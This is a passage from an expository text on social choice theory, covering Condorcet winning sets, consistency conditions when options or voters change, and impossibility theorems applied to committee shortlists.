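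A stable list need not be efficient. If all the voters submit the same ranking, the stable list of three contains two names that everyone ranks below the first. Single-peaked preferences guarantee a stable list only when the number of voters is odd, and the three-voter example shows that an odd number is not enough when preferences are not single-peaked.

### A weaker demand

In 2011, Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced a test that some short list always passes. A list passes, and is called a Condorcet winning set, if for every unlisted option, more than half of the voters prefer some listed option to it. The preferred listed option can differ from voter to voter. An unlisted option can therefore beat one or even every listed option in head-to-head votes, as long as fewer than half of the voters prefer it to all of them.

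In the three-voter example, {b, d} is a Condorcet winning set. Option a beats b, but only voter 1 prefers a to both b and d, and nobody prefers c to both. The lists {a, b} and {a, d} qualify for similar reasons, so a group that can't find a stable list of two can still choose from three Condorcet winning sets.

A fourth pair, {b, c}, also passes, although it contains the dominated option c. Only voter 1 prefers a to both b and c, and only voter 3 prefers d to both. But c isn't needed, because replacing it with d gives {b, d}, which also passes.

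Every Condorcet winning set can be made efficient without making it longer. Suppose y dominates a listed option x. If y is not on the list, it can replace x. Any voter who prefers an unlisted option other than x to the whole new list ranks that option above y, and therefore above x, so the same voter already preferred it to the old list. Nobody prefers x to the new list, because everyone ranks x below y. If y was already on the list, x can be deleted. Repeating this removes all the dominated options.

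In the six-voter example, the efficient pair {a, c} passes this test, although no efficient pair was stable. Neither a nor c is dominated. Option e beats c, but only voters 5 and 6 prefer e to both a and c, and fewer prefer b or d to both.

An efficient list may not be a Condorcet winning set. Suppose six voters rank six options in a cycle, so that the first submits (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6), the second (2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1), and so on. No option is dominated, so the list of 1 and 2 is efficient, but four voters prefer option 6 to both. Two opposite options, such as 3 and 6, avoid this, because at most two voters prefer any given alternative to both. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) uses this profile to show how much a second name can help, since with any single winner, five of the six voters would prefer the same other option.

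Efficiency is closer to sufficient when the options are assignments of things to people, such as courses to students. *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (Kavitha, Matuschke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2026) proves that any Pareto-optimal pair of assignments is a Condorcet winning set in a slightly weaker sense, meaning that against any rival assignment, at least as many people prefer their favourite from the pair as prefer the rival. Such a pair always exists when people rank the things they might get, even with ties.

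### How many names are enough?

Two names are not always enough. One example has 15 options in three groups of five, G, H and K. Five voters rank the groups GHK, five rank them HKG, and five rank them KGH. Within every group, each set of five voters ranks the five members in a cycle, like the six voters above.

If both listed options belong to the same group, say H, ten voters prefer every member of G to both of them. If one belongs to G and the other to H, ten voters rank all of G above all of H, and eight of those ten also prefer a particular unlisted member of G to the listed one. So eight of the 15 voters prefer that unlisted option to both listed ones. The other combinations of groups work the same way.

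Geist (2014), in *Finding Preference Profiles of Condorcet Dimension k via SAT*, used a computer to find the smallest profile with no winning pair, which has six voters and six options. For every pair, three of the six voters prefer the same third option to both. The pair fails because the definition requires more than half of the voters to be satisfied, and only half are.

For a short field with no ties, there is a simple way to find a list where every unlisted option loses to a listed one. With 14 options, the average option beats 6.5 of the other 13, so some option beats at least seven. Listing that option and setting aside everything it beats leaves at most six. One of these beats at least three of the other five, so repeating the step with it leaves at most two. The third name is whichever of those beats the other. The same method needs at most four names for up to 30 options and five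 for up to 62.

The number of names this method needs grows slowly but without limit. For years it was unclear whether some fixed number would be enough for any number of voters and options. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues proved that six names are always enough. *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) reduced this to five, which is still the best result.

*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Each option gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A voter's score for an option is the total weight of the options they rank below it. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are weights for which each option scores above t with at most a fraction 1 − t of the voters. With t = 0.67, for example, each option scores above 0.67 with at most 33% of the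 voters.

Next, draw five names at random according to the weights, allowing repeats. For each voter, arrange the options from worst to best as blocks on a line from 0 to 1, each as wide as the option's weight. Drawing a name is then the same as picking a random point on the line. If the point is above t, every option the voter prefers to the drawn name must score more than t. Call a voter covered if this condition on scores holds for at least one drawn name. The chance that all five draws leave a voter uncovered is at most t⁵, which is about 13% when t is 0.67. So some list of at most five names leaves no more than about 13% of the voters uncovered.

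Any voter who prefers an unlisted option to the whole list is either uncovered or gives that option a score above t. At most 13% of voters are uncovered, and at most 33% give the option a score above t. Before rounding, these bounds add up to 46.5%, so no majority prefers the option to the list. With four names, the best threshold gives a bound of 52.8%, so the proof narrowly fails.

The table shows what this proof guarantees for lists of other lengths. The last column comes from extending the example with 15 options.

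| Names on the list | Largest share that must prefer one unlisted option to the whole list, at most | Some elections force a share arbitrarily close to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 40% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 33.3% |
| 6 | 41.8% | 28.6% |

Charikar, Lassota and colleagues conjecture that the last column is correct, so three names always suffice. Colinot and Newman (2026), in *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs*, show that this question is equivalent to one about networks of arrows, but it remains open. Epoch AI's *Condorcet Winning Sets* includes finding an election that needs four names among its unsolved problems. Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026), in *MILP the Gap*, confirmed the conjecture by computer for every election with fewer than nine options and any number of voters. They also proved it for lists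 that contain at least eight ninths of the options, though few shortlists are that long.

Fewer names are enough when voters' preferences have some structure. If voters and options are points on a plane and voters prefer closer options, four names are enough, according to *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026). Three are enough if distance is measured along a grid of streets.

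For a hiring panel with an odd number of members and no ties, the simple method guarantees a list of four names for up to 30 applicants. The five-name theorem improves on that method only when there are more than 62 applicants.

### What the weaker test assumes

A Condorcet winning set can satisfy different voters with different names. This is reasonable if voters care mainly about the best option on the list, but an official who appoints one person may not choose the one a given voter prefers. Suppose the list in the 15-voter example contains one option from each group. Every voter's favourite group is then represented, but most voters will be disappointed whichever option the official picks.

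A stronger test requires every unlisted option to lose to some single listed option. The simple method above produces lists that pass, but they can become arbitrarily long as the number of options grows. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang prove in *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) that a fixed length is enough if the listed option may lose narrowly to the unlisted one. The guaranteed lengths are impractical, though. Song and colleagues report that the best bound is 3,927 names when, for each unlisted option, only 49% of voters need to prefer some single listed option to it.

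Song and colleagues suggest counting more than one listed name per voter. For example, a group could require that, for every unlisted option, at least half of the voters prefer at least two listed names to it. They prove that 19 names always suffice and that some elections need at least five. A voter with two acceptable names on the list has less to fear from the official's choice, but the guarantee is too weak to help a panel with three or four interview slots.

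### Minorities

Charles Dodgson, the mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, objected that choosing several people by majority tests wastes the votes of minorities. Suppose 60 voters rank p, q and r above s, t and u, and 40 voters rank s, t and u above p, q and r. The only stable list of three is {p, q, r}. That result would be hard to defend for a three-seat council, because 40% of the voters would have no representative.

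Barberà and Coelho reply that the list differs from a council because only one of the people on it will be appointed. The minority could not get a share of that single post. Adding s to the list would also let the official appoint someone whom 60 voters rank below three other candidates.

This is a good answer if the committee wants to limit the official to choices that most members support. It is weaker if the official is supposed to have a real choice, since a majority that agrees on three similar candidates can fill the whole list with them. The members' preferences about the list then depend partly on whom they expect the official to appoint.

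## Does an efficient list stay coherent when options are added or withdrawn?

So far the set of options has been fixed, but in practice it often changes. An applicant takes another job, a late proposal arrives, or a panel receives so many applications that it screens them in batches. The panel then applies its rule to several sets of options, and it would like the resulting lists to be consistent with one another.

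The field is the set of options available at a given moment. A rule now needs two inputs, the rankings and the field. The theorems below assume independence, which means that the list depends only on how voters rank the options in the field.

### Three kinds of coherence

Contraction consistency requires that a listed option stay on the list when other options are withdrawn. A panel whose selection rule has this property never has to cancel one person's interview because somebody else pulled out.

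Expansion consistency requires that an option listed in each of two fields also be listed when the fields are combined. Suppose a panel compares an internal candidate separately with two batches of outside applicants and lists the candidate both times. It would be odd to drop the candidate when the batches are combined.

A panel can screen options in stages by dividing them into groups, making a list from each group, and then applying the rule again to all the options on those lists. Path independence, which Charles Plott proposed in 1973, requires the final list to be the same as if the panel had considered every option at once. Under this condition, the order of comparison cannot favor the status quo, and no one can gain by choosing how to group the options.

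Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007) reprints his 1976 paper with Blair, Bordes and Kelly, which splits path independence into two parts. The first, contraction consistency, ensures that every option on the all-at-once list survives its heat and the final, but the heats could still leave extra names on the list. The second part prevents this by requiring that adding options to a field never just removes names from its list.

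The Pareto rule satisfies all three conditions. An undominated option stays undominated when others withdraw, and if nothing in either of two fields dominates it, nothing in the combined field does. Holding heats first doesn't change the final list either, because every dominated option is dominated by some undominated one, which survives its heats and rules out the dominated option in the final.

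### Withdrawals in the three-voter example

The rankings are (a, b, d, c), (b, d, c, a) and (d, c, a, b). The table shows what three efficient rules list when different options are withdrawn.

| Field | Pareto rule | Uncovered set | Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four options | a, b, d | a, b, d | d |
| a withdraws | b, d | b | b, d |
| b withdraws | a, d | d | d |
| c withdraws | a, b, d | a, b, d | a, b, d |
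| d withdraws | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c |

When b withdraws, d beats both remaining options, so the uncovered set shrinks to {d}. The Pareto rule keeps a, because a is still voter 1's favourite. One reason to drop a is that its only win was over b. But a panel that had already invited a, b and d would have to tell a that the invitation depended on b staying in.

No rule that settles pairs by majority can avoid this. The rule has to list at least one option from {a, b, d}. If it lists a, contraction consistency requires it to list a from {a, d} too, but d beats a. The same problem arises for b, which loses to a, and for d, which loses to b. In *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022) conclude from this kind of cycle that contraction consistency is unacceptable for voting.

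The Borda rule has a different problem. It lists a, b and d when c is absent, but only d when c is present. So adding c, which everyone ranks below d, removes a and b from the list, even though b beats c.

Incoherence can also make a group's final list inefficient. Suppose a panel uses the uncovered set and starts with only b and d. It lists b and rejects d. Then a and c apply, and the panel compares them with b. The three form a majority cycle, so it lists them all. Each choice was efficient among the options compared, but the final list includes c, which everyone ranks below the rejected d. With the Pareto rule, d would have survived the first round.

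### Full coherence requires a dictator

Full coherence, Arrow's condition, is stronger. It requires that when options are withdrawn and at least one listed option remains, the new list consist of exactly the originally listed options that remain.

Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, state the version of Arrow's theorem that applies to lists. Suppose there are at least two voters and at least three options, and the rule must work for every profile and for every field of two or three options. Then no rule satisfies all of the following:

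- Full coherence.
- Independence.
- Weak Pareto optimality, applied to the options in the field.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose favourites in the field always include the whole list.

The theorem holds whether or not voters can be indifferent between options.

The Pareto rule satisfies every condition except full coherence. In the example, c joins the list when d withdraws, although a and b are still there. This seems reasonable, because the only objection to c was that d was better. Full coherence is therefore a doubtful requirement for a shortlist.

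A group can get full coherence by giving up independence instead. If it calculates Borda scores once and keeps them when c withdraws, it always chooses from the same ranking, so its lists stay coherent. But d then finishes ahead of a and b only because of how voters ranked c, which is no longer available. According to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), Arrow's theorem imposes this trade-off on efficient rules in general.

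Giving up efficiency doesn't help, because Robert Wilson proved in 1972 that the other conditions then leave only rules that ignore the voters or depend on a single voter. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2021) gives a precise version for rules that produce a group ranking. If any option can be ranked above any other under some combination of voters' preferences, there must be either a dictator or an "inverse dictator", whose preferences the group always reverses.

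### Path independence requires an oligarchy

Path independence is weaker than full coherence, and the Pareto rule satisfies it without a dictator. But Blair, Bordes, Kelly and Suzumura proved that with at least three options, every rule that works for all profiles and satisfies independence, efficiency and path independence has a weak dictator. This is a voter whose preferred option is always on the list when there are only two to choose from.

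The result builds on a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved around 1970 about rules that compare options. It shows that the voters with this power form an oligarchy, whose members can exclude an option if they all agree. The argument is short when rankings have no ties.

Say that x excludes y if the rule lists only x from {x, y}. Suppose x excludes y and y excludes z. If the group compares y and z first, only y survives, and comparing it with x leaves only x. If the group compares x and y first, only x survives, and the group then compares it with z. Path independence requires the same result in either order, so x must exclude z, which makes exclusion transitive.

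A set of voters is decisive if, for every pair of options x and y, x excludes y whenever all voters in the set prefer x to y, whatever the other voters prefer.

1. Suppose that x excludes y at some profile, and let G be the set of voters who prefer x to y there. Then G is decisive. To see why, take a third option z. Let the members of G rank x first, y second and z third, and let everyone else put y above both x and z. Then x still excludes y by independence, and y excludes z because everyone prefers it. So x excludes z. Only the members of G had to prefer x to z, so they can always secure this result. Similar steps cover every other pair.

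2. If G and H are both decisive, so are the voters who belong to both. Let these voters rank (x, y, z). Let those only in G rank (z, x, y), those only in H rank (y, z, x), and the rest rank (z, y, x). Then x excludes y because of G, and y excludes z because of H, so x excludes z. Only the voters in both sets prefer x to z, so by step 1 they are decisive. There must be at least one such voter, or x would exclude z although everyone prefers z.

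3. Efficiency makes the whole group decisive. By step 2, the voters who belong to every decisive set are themselves a decisive set. These voters are the oligarchy.

4. Each member has a veto. Suppose a member prefers x to y, but y excludes x. By step 1, the voters who prefer y to x are decisive. But this set leaves out a member of the oligarchy, which is impossible.

Arrow's theorem follows if we also require full coherence, because an oligarchy can then have only one member. Suppose it had more than one, and one member ranks (x, z, y) while everybody else ranks (y, x, z). The vetoes keep both options listed from {x, y} and from {y, z}, but only x is listed from {x, z} because everyone prefers x to z. From all three options, the rule can't list z, because z would then also have to be listed from {x, z}. If it lists y, full coherence requires it to list only y from {y, z}. If it lists only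 x, full coherence requires it to list only x from {x, y}. Both cases contradict the vetoes.

### From oligarchy to the Pareto rule

The vetoes apply to choices between two options. When there are more, a path-independent rule can leave out an option that it would list against each of the others alone. The rule that lists every voter's favourite does this when the voters' rankings are (x, y, z) and (z, y, x). It lists y from {x, y} and from {y, z}, but only x and z from all three. The rule is path independent but violates expansion consistency.

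If we add expansion consistency, the rule must list every option that no other option excludes. With strict rankings, the rule then leaves an option off the list exactly when every member of the oligarchy prefers the same alternative to it. This is the Pareto rule applied only to the oligarchy's rankings.

If a rule is anonymous, either everyone is in the oligarchy or nobody is. The oligarchy can't be empty, so it includes everyone. So with strict rankings, at least three options and every profile allowed, the Pareto rule is the only anonymous rule that satisfies efficiency, independence, path independence and expansion consistency.

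The original version is Sen's 1969 theorem about the Pareto extension rule. Its conditions are independence, anonymity, strong Pareto optimality, and a complete group preference whose strict part is transitive. Sen needs the strong version of Pareto optimality because he allows voters to be indifferent.

This is a better argument for the Pareto rule than Kelly's characterisation, because a group that screens in stages has practical reasons to want these conditions. But the drawback is the same, since giving everyone a veto turns disagreement into what the 1976 paper calls "widespread social indifference". Holliday and Kelley think that such rules may suit some small committees that value unanimity, but not groups in which conflicts are bound to arise.

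### Large groups with few options

A group that gives up path independence but keeps both contraction and expansion consistency can sometimes avoid vetoes. Sen showed in 1971 that a set of choices satisfies both conditions exactly when a single preference relation without cycles explains them all. The list consists of the options that no other available option beats. Deciding each comparison by simple majority can produce cycles, but requiring a large enough supermajority prevents them.

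If there are m options, the rule can drop an option when more than a fraction (m − 1)/m of the voters prefer the same alternative, which is more than 75% for four options. The threshold can't be lower, because in the earlier cycle with four voters and four options, each option loses to another by three votes to one, and the list would be empty if 75% were enough.

This rule is efficient, anonymous and neutral. In the earlier example with 999 like-minded voters and one dissenter, it lists only a. But Holliday and Kelley consider the threshold impractically high once there are more than a few options, since it reaches 90% with ten.

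The rule also doesn't help a typical hiring panel, such as five people choosing among eight applicants. If there are at least as many options as voters, more than (m − 1)/m of the voters means all of them, so the rule is the Pareto rule again. Felix Brandt and Paul Harrenstein, in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, cite a theorem by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks that if there are more options than voters, every efficient and neutral rule that satisfies contraction and expansion consistency gives some voter a veto over pairs.

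### Treating the list as a unit

Brandt and Harrenstein think that the conditions look at the wrong thing. A list rule chooses lists, but contraction and expansion consistency follow individual options. They propose two conditions on the list as a whole:

- If only unlisted options withdraw, the list doesn't change.
- If two fields produce the same list, the combined field produces it too.

The first condition holds exactly when some preference relation between lists explains every choice, so that the rule always picks the best list available. Such rules are called set-rationalizable. One list ranks above another if the rule chooses it from all the options in either list. In the cycle among a, b and d, {a} ranks above {b}, {b} above {d}, and {d} above {a}. But {a, b, d} ranks above all three, so the cycle no longer prevents a best choice.

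The top cycle, the minimal covering set, the essential set, the Pareto rule and the rule that lists every voter's favourite all satisfy both conditions. All of them except the top cycle are efficient.

The uncovered set fails the first condition, as the earlier example with the fifth option e showed. Every rule that adds up points for positions also fails it, including plurality rule and the Borda rule. Suppose three voters rank the options (x, z, y), two rank them (y, x, z) and one ranks them (z, y, x). Plurality rule and the Borda rule both list only x. If z is withdrawn, x and y tie at three votes each, so y joins the list.

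A group that worries about strategic nominations should want the first condition, because it ensures that a new nominee who doesn't make the list can't change it. But the condition doesn't cover the withdrawal of a listed option, which matters most to a panel that has already sent out invitations. In the three-voter example, the minimal covering set is {a, b, d}, and when b withdraws it shrinks to {d}, as does the uncovered set.

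The first condition also makes lists longer. In a three-way cycle where a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a, any rule that satisfies the condition and settles pairs by majority must list all three options. If it listed only a, it would still have to list only a after b was withdrawn, but d beats a. If it listed a and b, it would still have to list both after d was withdrawn, but a beats b.

### Preferences that depend on the field

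Brandt and Dong (2022), in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, keep the idea that a preference between options explains the list, but they allow this preference to vary with the set of available options. If the group prefers x to y in some set, it must still prefer x to y when other options are withdrawn, but adding options can cancel the preference. Christopher Tyson proved in 2008 that the choices that can be explained this way are exactly those that satisfy expansion consistency.

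Holliday and Kelley defend such shifting preferences. The margin of a over b depends only on how voters compare a and b, but the margin the group should require can depend on the other options. They compare this to the word "tall", whose meaning depends on who else is being compared. In the three-voter example, a's 2–1 win over b is enough to reject b when they are the only options. When d is present, the same reasoning would reject all three.

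Brandt and Dong show that many rules with this property work the same way. These rules start with all the majority wins, delete some of the wins in each cycle, and list every option that has no remaining defeat. They differ in which wins they delete. The table assumes no ties.

| Rule | Wins it deletes | List in the three-voter example | Always efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | Every win in a cycle | a, b, c, d | no |
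| Uncovered set | Every win in a cycle of three | a, b, d | yes |
| Split Cycle | The narrowest win or wins in each cycle | a, b, d | yes |
| Two-stage majoritarian choice | In each cycle, the win of whichever option comes first in a fixed order | one option, depending on the order | no |

Split Cycle is efficient because it never deletes a unanimous win. A unanimous win has the largest possible margin, so it could be the narrowest in a cycle only if every win in the cycle were unanimous. That is impossible, because each voter's own ranking would then be circular.

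Two-stage majoritarian choice always picks a single option, but it isn't neutral, and its fixed order can lead to an inefficient choice. If the order is d, b, a, c, the rule deletes d's wins over a and c, and b's win over c. It then picks c, the only option with no remaining defeat, even though everyone ranks c below d.

The minimal covering set doesn't satisfy expansion consistency. In the five-option example, the rankings are (a, b, e, d, c), (b, d, c, a, e) and (c, e, d, a, b). Option c is in a three-way cycle with a and b, and in another with d and e, so it is in the minimal covering set of both {a, b, c} and {c, d, e}. The minimal covering set of all five options, however, is {a, b, d}, which excludes c.

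A stronger form of expansion consistency conflicts with efficiency. It requires that if a larger field's list includes any option from a smaller field, it also include everything that the smaller field lists. Suppose the rule settles pairs by majority. In the three-voter example, if d is on the list, then b must be too, because b is the one listed from {b, d}. For the same reason, if b is on the list, a must be, and if a is, c must be. Since the rule must list something, it always lists c, which is inefficient. The top cycle satisfies this condition, so it can't be efficient.

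### Keeping out spoilers while keeping the list short

Expansion consistency matters in ordinary elections because it prevents spoilers. Polls suggest that Al Gore would have beaten George W. Bush in Florida in 2000 if they had been the only candidates, but Bush won with Ralph Nader also running. Holliday and colleagues note that plurality rule allows spoilers and study a mild condition that forbids them.

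Binary expansion consistency requires a listed option x to stay on the list when a new option y arrives, if the rule would list only x from {x, y}. Full expansion consistency implies this condition, but some rules, such as the Banks set, satisfy only the weaker one.

The rules known to satisfy it tend to produce longer lists than other well-known methods. To find out whether this is unavoidable, Holliday and colleagues combine the condition with three demands for a short list:

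- Decisive pairs: if there are only two options and they don't tie, the rule lists one of them.
- No growth: if x is on the list, and a new option arrives that loses to x in the sense above, the list doesn't get longer.
- Near-decisiveness: if no two pairs of options have the same majority margin, the rule lists only one option.

The top cycle violates the no-growth condition in the three-voter example. It lists all three options from {a, b, d}, and when c is added, it lists all four, even though c loses to b. The uncovered set violates the condition in the five-option example, where adding e brings c onto the list.

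Holliday and colleagues prove two impossibility theorems for anonymous and neutral rules. If there can be six options, no such rule satisfies binary expansion consistency, decisive pairs and no growth together, although some rule does with up to five. If there can be four options, no such rule satisfies both binary expansion consistency and near-decisiveness, although Split Cycle and several other rules do with up to three. Neither theorem assumes efficiency, so a group can't avoid these conflicts by allowing dominated options on its list.

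The second theorem relies on making two different options win in overlapping sets of options. Take three options in a cycle with unequal margins. The rule must pick one of them, say x. Now add a fourth option so that another three of the four form a similar cycle. By neutrality, the rule picks the option in the corresponding position there, say y. If x and y each beat the option missing from their own cycle, binary expansion consistency puts both on the list chosen from all four, even though all the margins differ. To turn this into a proof by hand, Holliday and colleagues also assume that the result doesn't change when the electorate is multiplied or when one copy of every possible ranking is removed.

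They needed a computer to drop these assumptions, and used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to assign true or false to each of a set of statements so that given constraints hold. Here each statement has the form "the rule returns this list in this situation", and the constraints express the axioms. If no assignment satisfies all the constraints, no rule satisfies all the axioms.

Six voters can rank five options in almost three trillion ways, too many profiles to check one by one. Holliday and colleagues therefore proved that if any rule satisfied the axioms, so would a simpler one. For the first theorem, the simpler rule depends only on which option beats which, which leaves 75 patterns with two to six options. For the second, it depends only on the margins. Using the margins 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 gave 2,086 patterns and about 38,000 constraints, which the solver found to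 be contradictory.

Holliday and colleagues checked the second search with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. A smaller set of 716 patterns is enough for the contradiction, and they used Lean to confirm that any rule satisfying the axioms would also satisfy the constraints built from them. Several standard solvers, run outside Lean, all found the constraints contradictory. The first search wasn't verified this way, but they give a proof by hand for fields of up to seven options.

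These conflicts matter less for a shortlist than for an election. A panel that wants several names has no reason to insist on near-decisiveness. The condition also rarely applies to a small panel, because four options form six pairs, and six different margins require at least 11 voters. The no-growth condition is more relevant, since a panel may well object if a weak late applicant makes its list longer.

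Such a panel could drop the requirement for decisive pairs. Holliday and colleagues describe a rule called Pareto scoring, which lists whichever undominated options dominate the most others. It is efficient, anonymous and neutral, and it satisfies binary expansion consistency and no growth. In the three-voter example it picks d, the only option that dominates another.

But Pareto scoring, like the Pareto rule, is sensitive to a single dissenter. It is also easy to manipulate, because a supplier with an undominated bid could submit several slightly worse copies of it, and each copy would raise the original's score.

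## Does the list respond sensibly when more voters take part?

Voters come and go as well as options. A panel member who was ill may send in a ranking a day late, or two offices may vote separately and then pool their ballots. Three conditions describe how a list should react:

- Reinforcement: if the lists of two separate groups overlap, the list for both groups together consists of exactly the options they have in common.
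- Positive involvement: if x is on the list and a new voter joins who ranks x first, x stays on the list.
- Resolvability: if the list has several options, then for each of them there is a ranking that one new voter could submit to make it the only option listed.

Nicolaus Tideman proposed resolvability in 1986. Under this requirement, a list of several names is a tie that one more vote should be able to break.

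### The Pareto list only grows

If rankings are strict and x is undominated, then for every other option, at least one voter prefers x to it. Those voters remain when others join, so x stays undominated. New voters can lengthen the Pareto list but never shorten it. A newcomer adds a dominated option to the list by preferring it to every option that dominated it before.

In the three-voter example, with the rankings (a, b, d, c), (b, d, c, a) and (d, c, a, b), the list is {a, b, d}. If a fourth voter ranks c above d, c joins the list, which then contains all four options however many more people vote.

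The Pareto rule satisfies positive involvement because an additional voter can't remove a candidate from the shortlist. It fails resolvability for the same reason. But a panel can send out invitations before the last ballots arrive, knowing that it won't have to withdraw any.

The Pareto rule also fails reinforcement. If one voter prefers x to y, that voter's list is {x}. If two other voters disagree about x and y, their list is {x, y}. The lists have only x in common, but the list for all three voters is {x, y}. The rule does satisfy a weaker form of reinforcement, which says that the joint list must contain every common option but may contain others.

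If voters can be indifferent between options, adding a voter can shrink the list. Suppose everyone is indifferent between x and y, and no option dominates either. Both are listed, but y drops off when a new voter who prefers x joins. Positive involvement still holds, because no option can dominate one that a voter ranks strictly first.

### Rules that add up points

The Borda rule satisfies reinforcement because an option's total score is the sum of its scores in the two groups. An option with the highest score in both groups therefore has the highest total, and any option that scores lower in either group has a lower total. The same argument works for every rule that gives a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking. According to Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Peyton Young proved a converse in 1975. Any anonymous and neutral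 rule that satisfies reinforcement is a point-scoring rule, provided that a small group of newcomers can do no more than break ties once the electorate is large enough.

Borda lists are always efficient, but they can leave out a Condorcet winner, as the example with 21 voters in the first section showed. Changing the number of points does not solve this problem. Suppose 11 voters submit these rankings:

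| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | x, y, z |
| 3 | y, z, x |
| 2 | y, x, z |
| 2 | z, x, y |

Option x beats both y and z by 6–5. But y has five first places, four second places and two last places, while x has four first places, four second places and three last places. Every scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for last, and never gives more for a lower place than for a higher one, lists only y.

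### Reinforcement conflicts with choosing the Condorcet winner

Young and Levenglick proved in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977) that, with three or more options, no list rule can satisfy reinforcement and also choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A later proof by Keyvan Kardel needs only nine voters.

Of nine voters, two submit the ranking (x, y, z), two submit (y, z, x) and two submit (z, x, y). These six have no Condorcet winner, but the rule must list something. Suppose it lists x (the same argument works for y or z with the names changed). The other three voters submit (x, z, y), (x, z, y) and (z, x, y). Among these three, x beats both other options, so the rule lists only x. By reinforcement, x must be on the joint list because both groups list it. But among all nine voters, z beats both x and y by 5–4, so the rule must list only z, which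 is a contradiction.

This proof uses only the weaker form of reinforcement. Young and Levenglick's own argument shows that the conflict can start from any group in which every option loses to another, not just from a special cycle. If the rule lists an option x for that group and x loses to y, they construct a second group in which x is the Condorcet winner, but y becomes the Condorcet winner when two copies of the first group are added.

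Brandt and colleagues used a computer to show that eight voters are enough for the conflict, and that five are enough if the rule is also anonymous and neutral. The five-voter proof is short if the rule must be efficient too. Two voters submit (x, y, z) and (y, x, z). An efficient rule leaves out z, and an anonymous and neutral one must then list both x and y. The other three voters form a cycle, so an anonymous and neutral rule lists all three options. Reinforcement requires the joint list to be {x, y}, but x beats both y and z by 3–2, so a rule that always selects the majority winner must list x alone.

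Reinforcement seems the better condition to give up. In the nine-voter example, z's weakness among the first six voters was losing to y by 4–2. All three newcomers prefer z to y, which removes that weakness. Their preference appears in their rankings but not in their list, {x}. Reinforcement compares only the lists, so it treats the two groups as agreeing on x, even though x tied with two other options among the first six voters and won outright among the newcomers.

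Young and Levenglick avoided the conflict by having the rule return rankings instead of options. Kemeny's rule returns the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise comparisons as possible, or several rankings if they tie. Young and Levenglick proved that it is the only neutral rule that respects majority comparisons in Condorcet's sense and satisfies reinforcement for rankings. This form of reinforcement does not apply when two groups agree on their first choice but rank the rest differently. In the three-voter example, Kemeny's rule returns (b, d, c, a), which agrees with 12 of the voters' 18 comparisons.

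### Can support for an option remove it?

Positive involvement, unlike reinforcement, is compatible with choosing the Condorcet winner, but many well-known majority-based rules violate it. The top cycle in the three-voter example is {a, b, c, d}. If two more voters both submit (c, d, a, b), then d beats c by 3–2, b by 3–2 and a by 4–1. The top cycle becomes {d}, so adding two voters who rank c first has removed c from the list.

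The same construction works whenever a rule that respects Condorcet winners lists a dominated option x. Suppose all n voters rank y above x, and nothing dominates y. If n − 1 new voters join, all ranking x first and y second, then y beats x by n to n − 1. For any other option z, at least one original voter and all the newcomers prefer y to z, so y beats z too. The rule must now list only y, so the newcomers have removed their favourite, which violates positive involvement. With strict rankings, a rule that satisfies positive involvement and always chooses the Condorcet winner is therefore efficient.

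The argument is a special case of a lemma by Joaquín Pérez, who adapted a result of Hervé Moulin's. By this lemma, such a rule can list x only if every option that beats x loses to some other option by at least as large a margin. Options that pass this test are called defensible.

The uncovered set is efficient but violates positive involvement. Suppose two voters submit (z, y, x), two submit (y, x, z) and one submits (x, z, y). Then y beats x by 4–1, x beats z by 3–2, and z beats y by 3–2, so the uncovered set contains all three. If two more voters submit (x, y, z), y beats both others by 4–3, and x drops out of the uncovered set even though both new voters rank it first.

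Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, stress that such a voter need not regret taking part. In the top-cycle example, the newcomers replaced a list containing their two worst options with the certainty of their second choice, which they may well prefer. The problem is that more support for c counted against c. In Holliday and Pacuit's simulations, violations became considerably more frequent as the number of options grew. Violations can be rare in absolute terms, but a single voter rarely changes the result at all, and under some rules a large share of the changes a voter does cause hurt that voter's favourite.

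A stricter condition, participation, requires that no voter ever get a worse result by voting. Moulin proved in 1988 that no rule for choosing a single winner from four or more options can satisfy participation and always choose the Condorcet winner. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, showed that this conflict begins at 12 voters, and that with four options some rule meets both requirements for up to 11. For rules that choose a list, the conflict begins at 17 voters if people judge a list by its best option, and at 14 if they judge it by its worst.

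Participation is harder to justify than positive involvement. A new voter who ranks x above y may rank another option above both. If that option threatens x but not y, it's unsurprising that the new ballot helps y and hurts x.

### Holliday's impossibility theorem

Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement and resolvability*, proves that no list rule satisfies all of the following:

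- Condorcet winner criterion: if an option beats every other option, the rule lists only that option.
- Condorcet loser criterion: the rule never lists an option that loses to every other option.
- Positive involvement.
- Resolvability.

Dropping any one of the conditions makes the other three compatible. The table assumes strict rankings.

| Rule | What it lists | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|
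| Borda | The option with the most points | Condorcet winner |
| Leximax | The option whose worst result against another option is best, with ties broken by the next-worst result | Condorcet loser |
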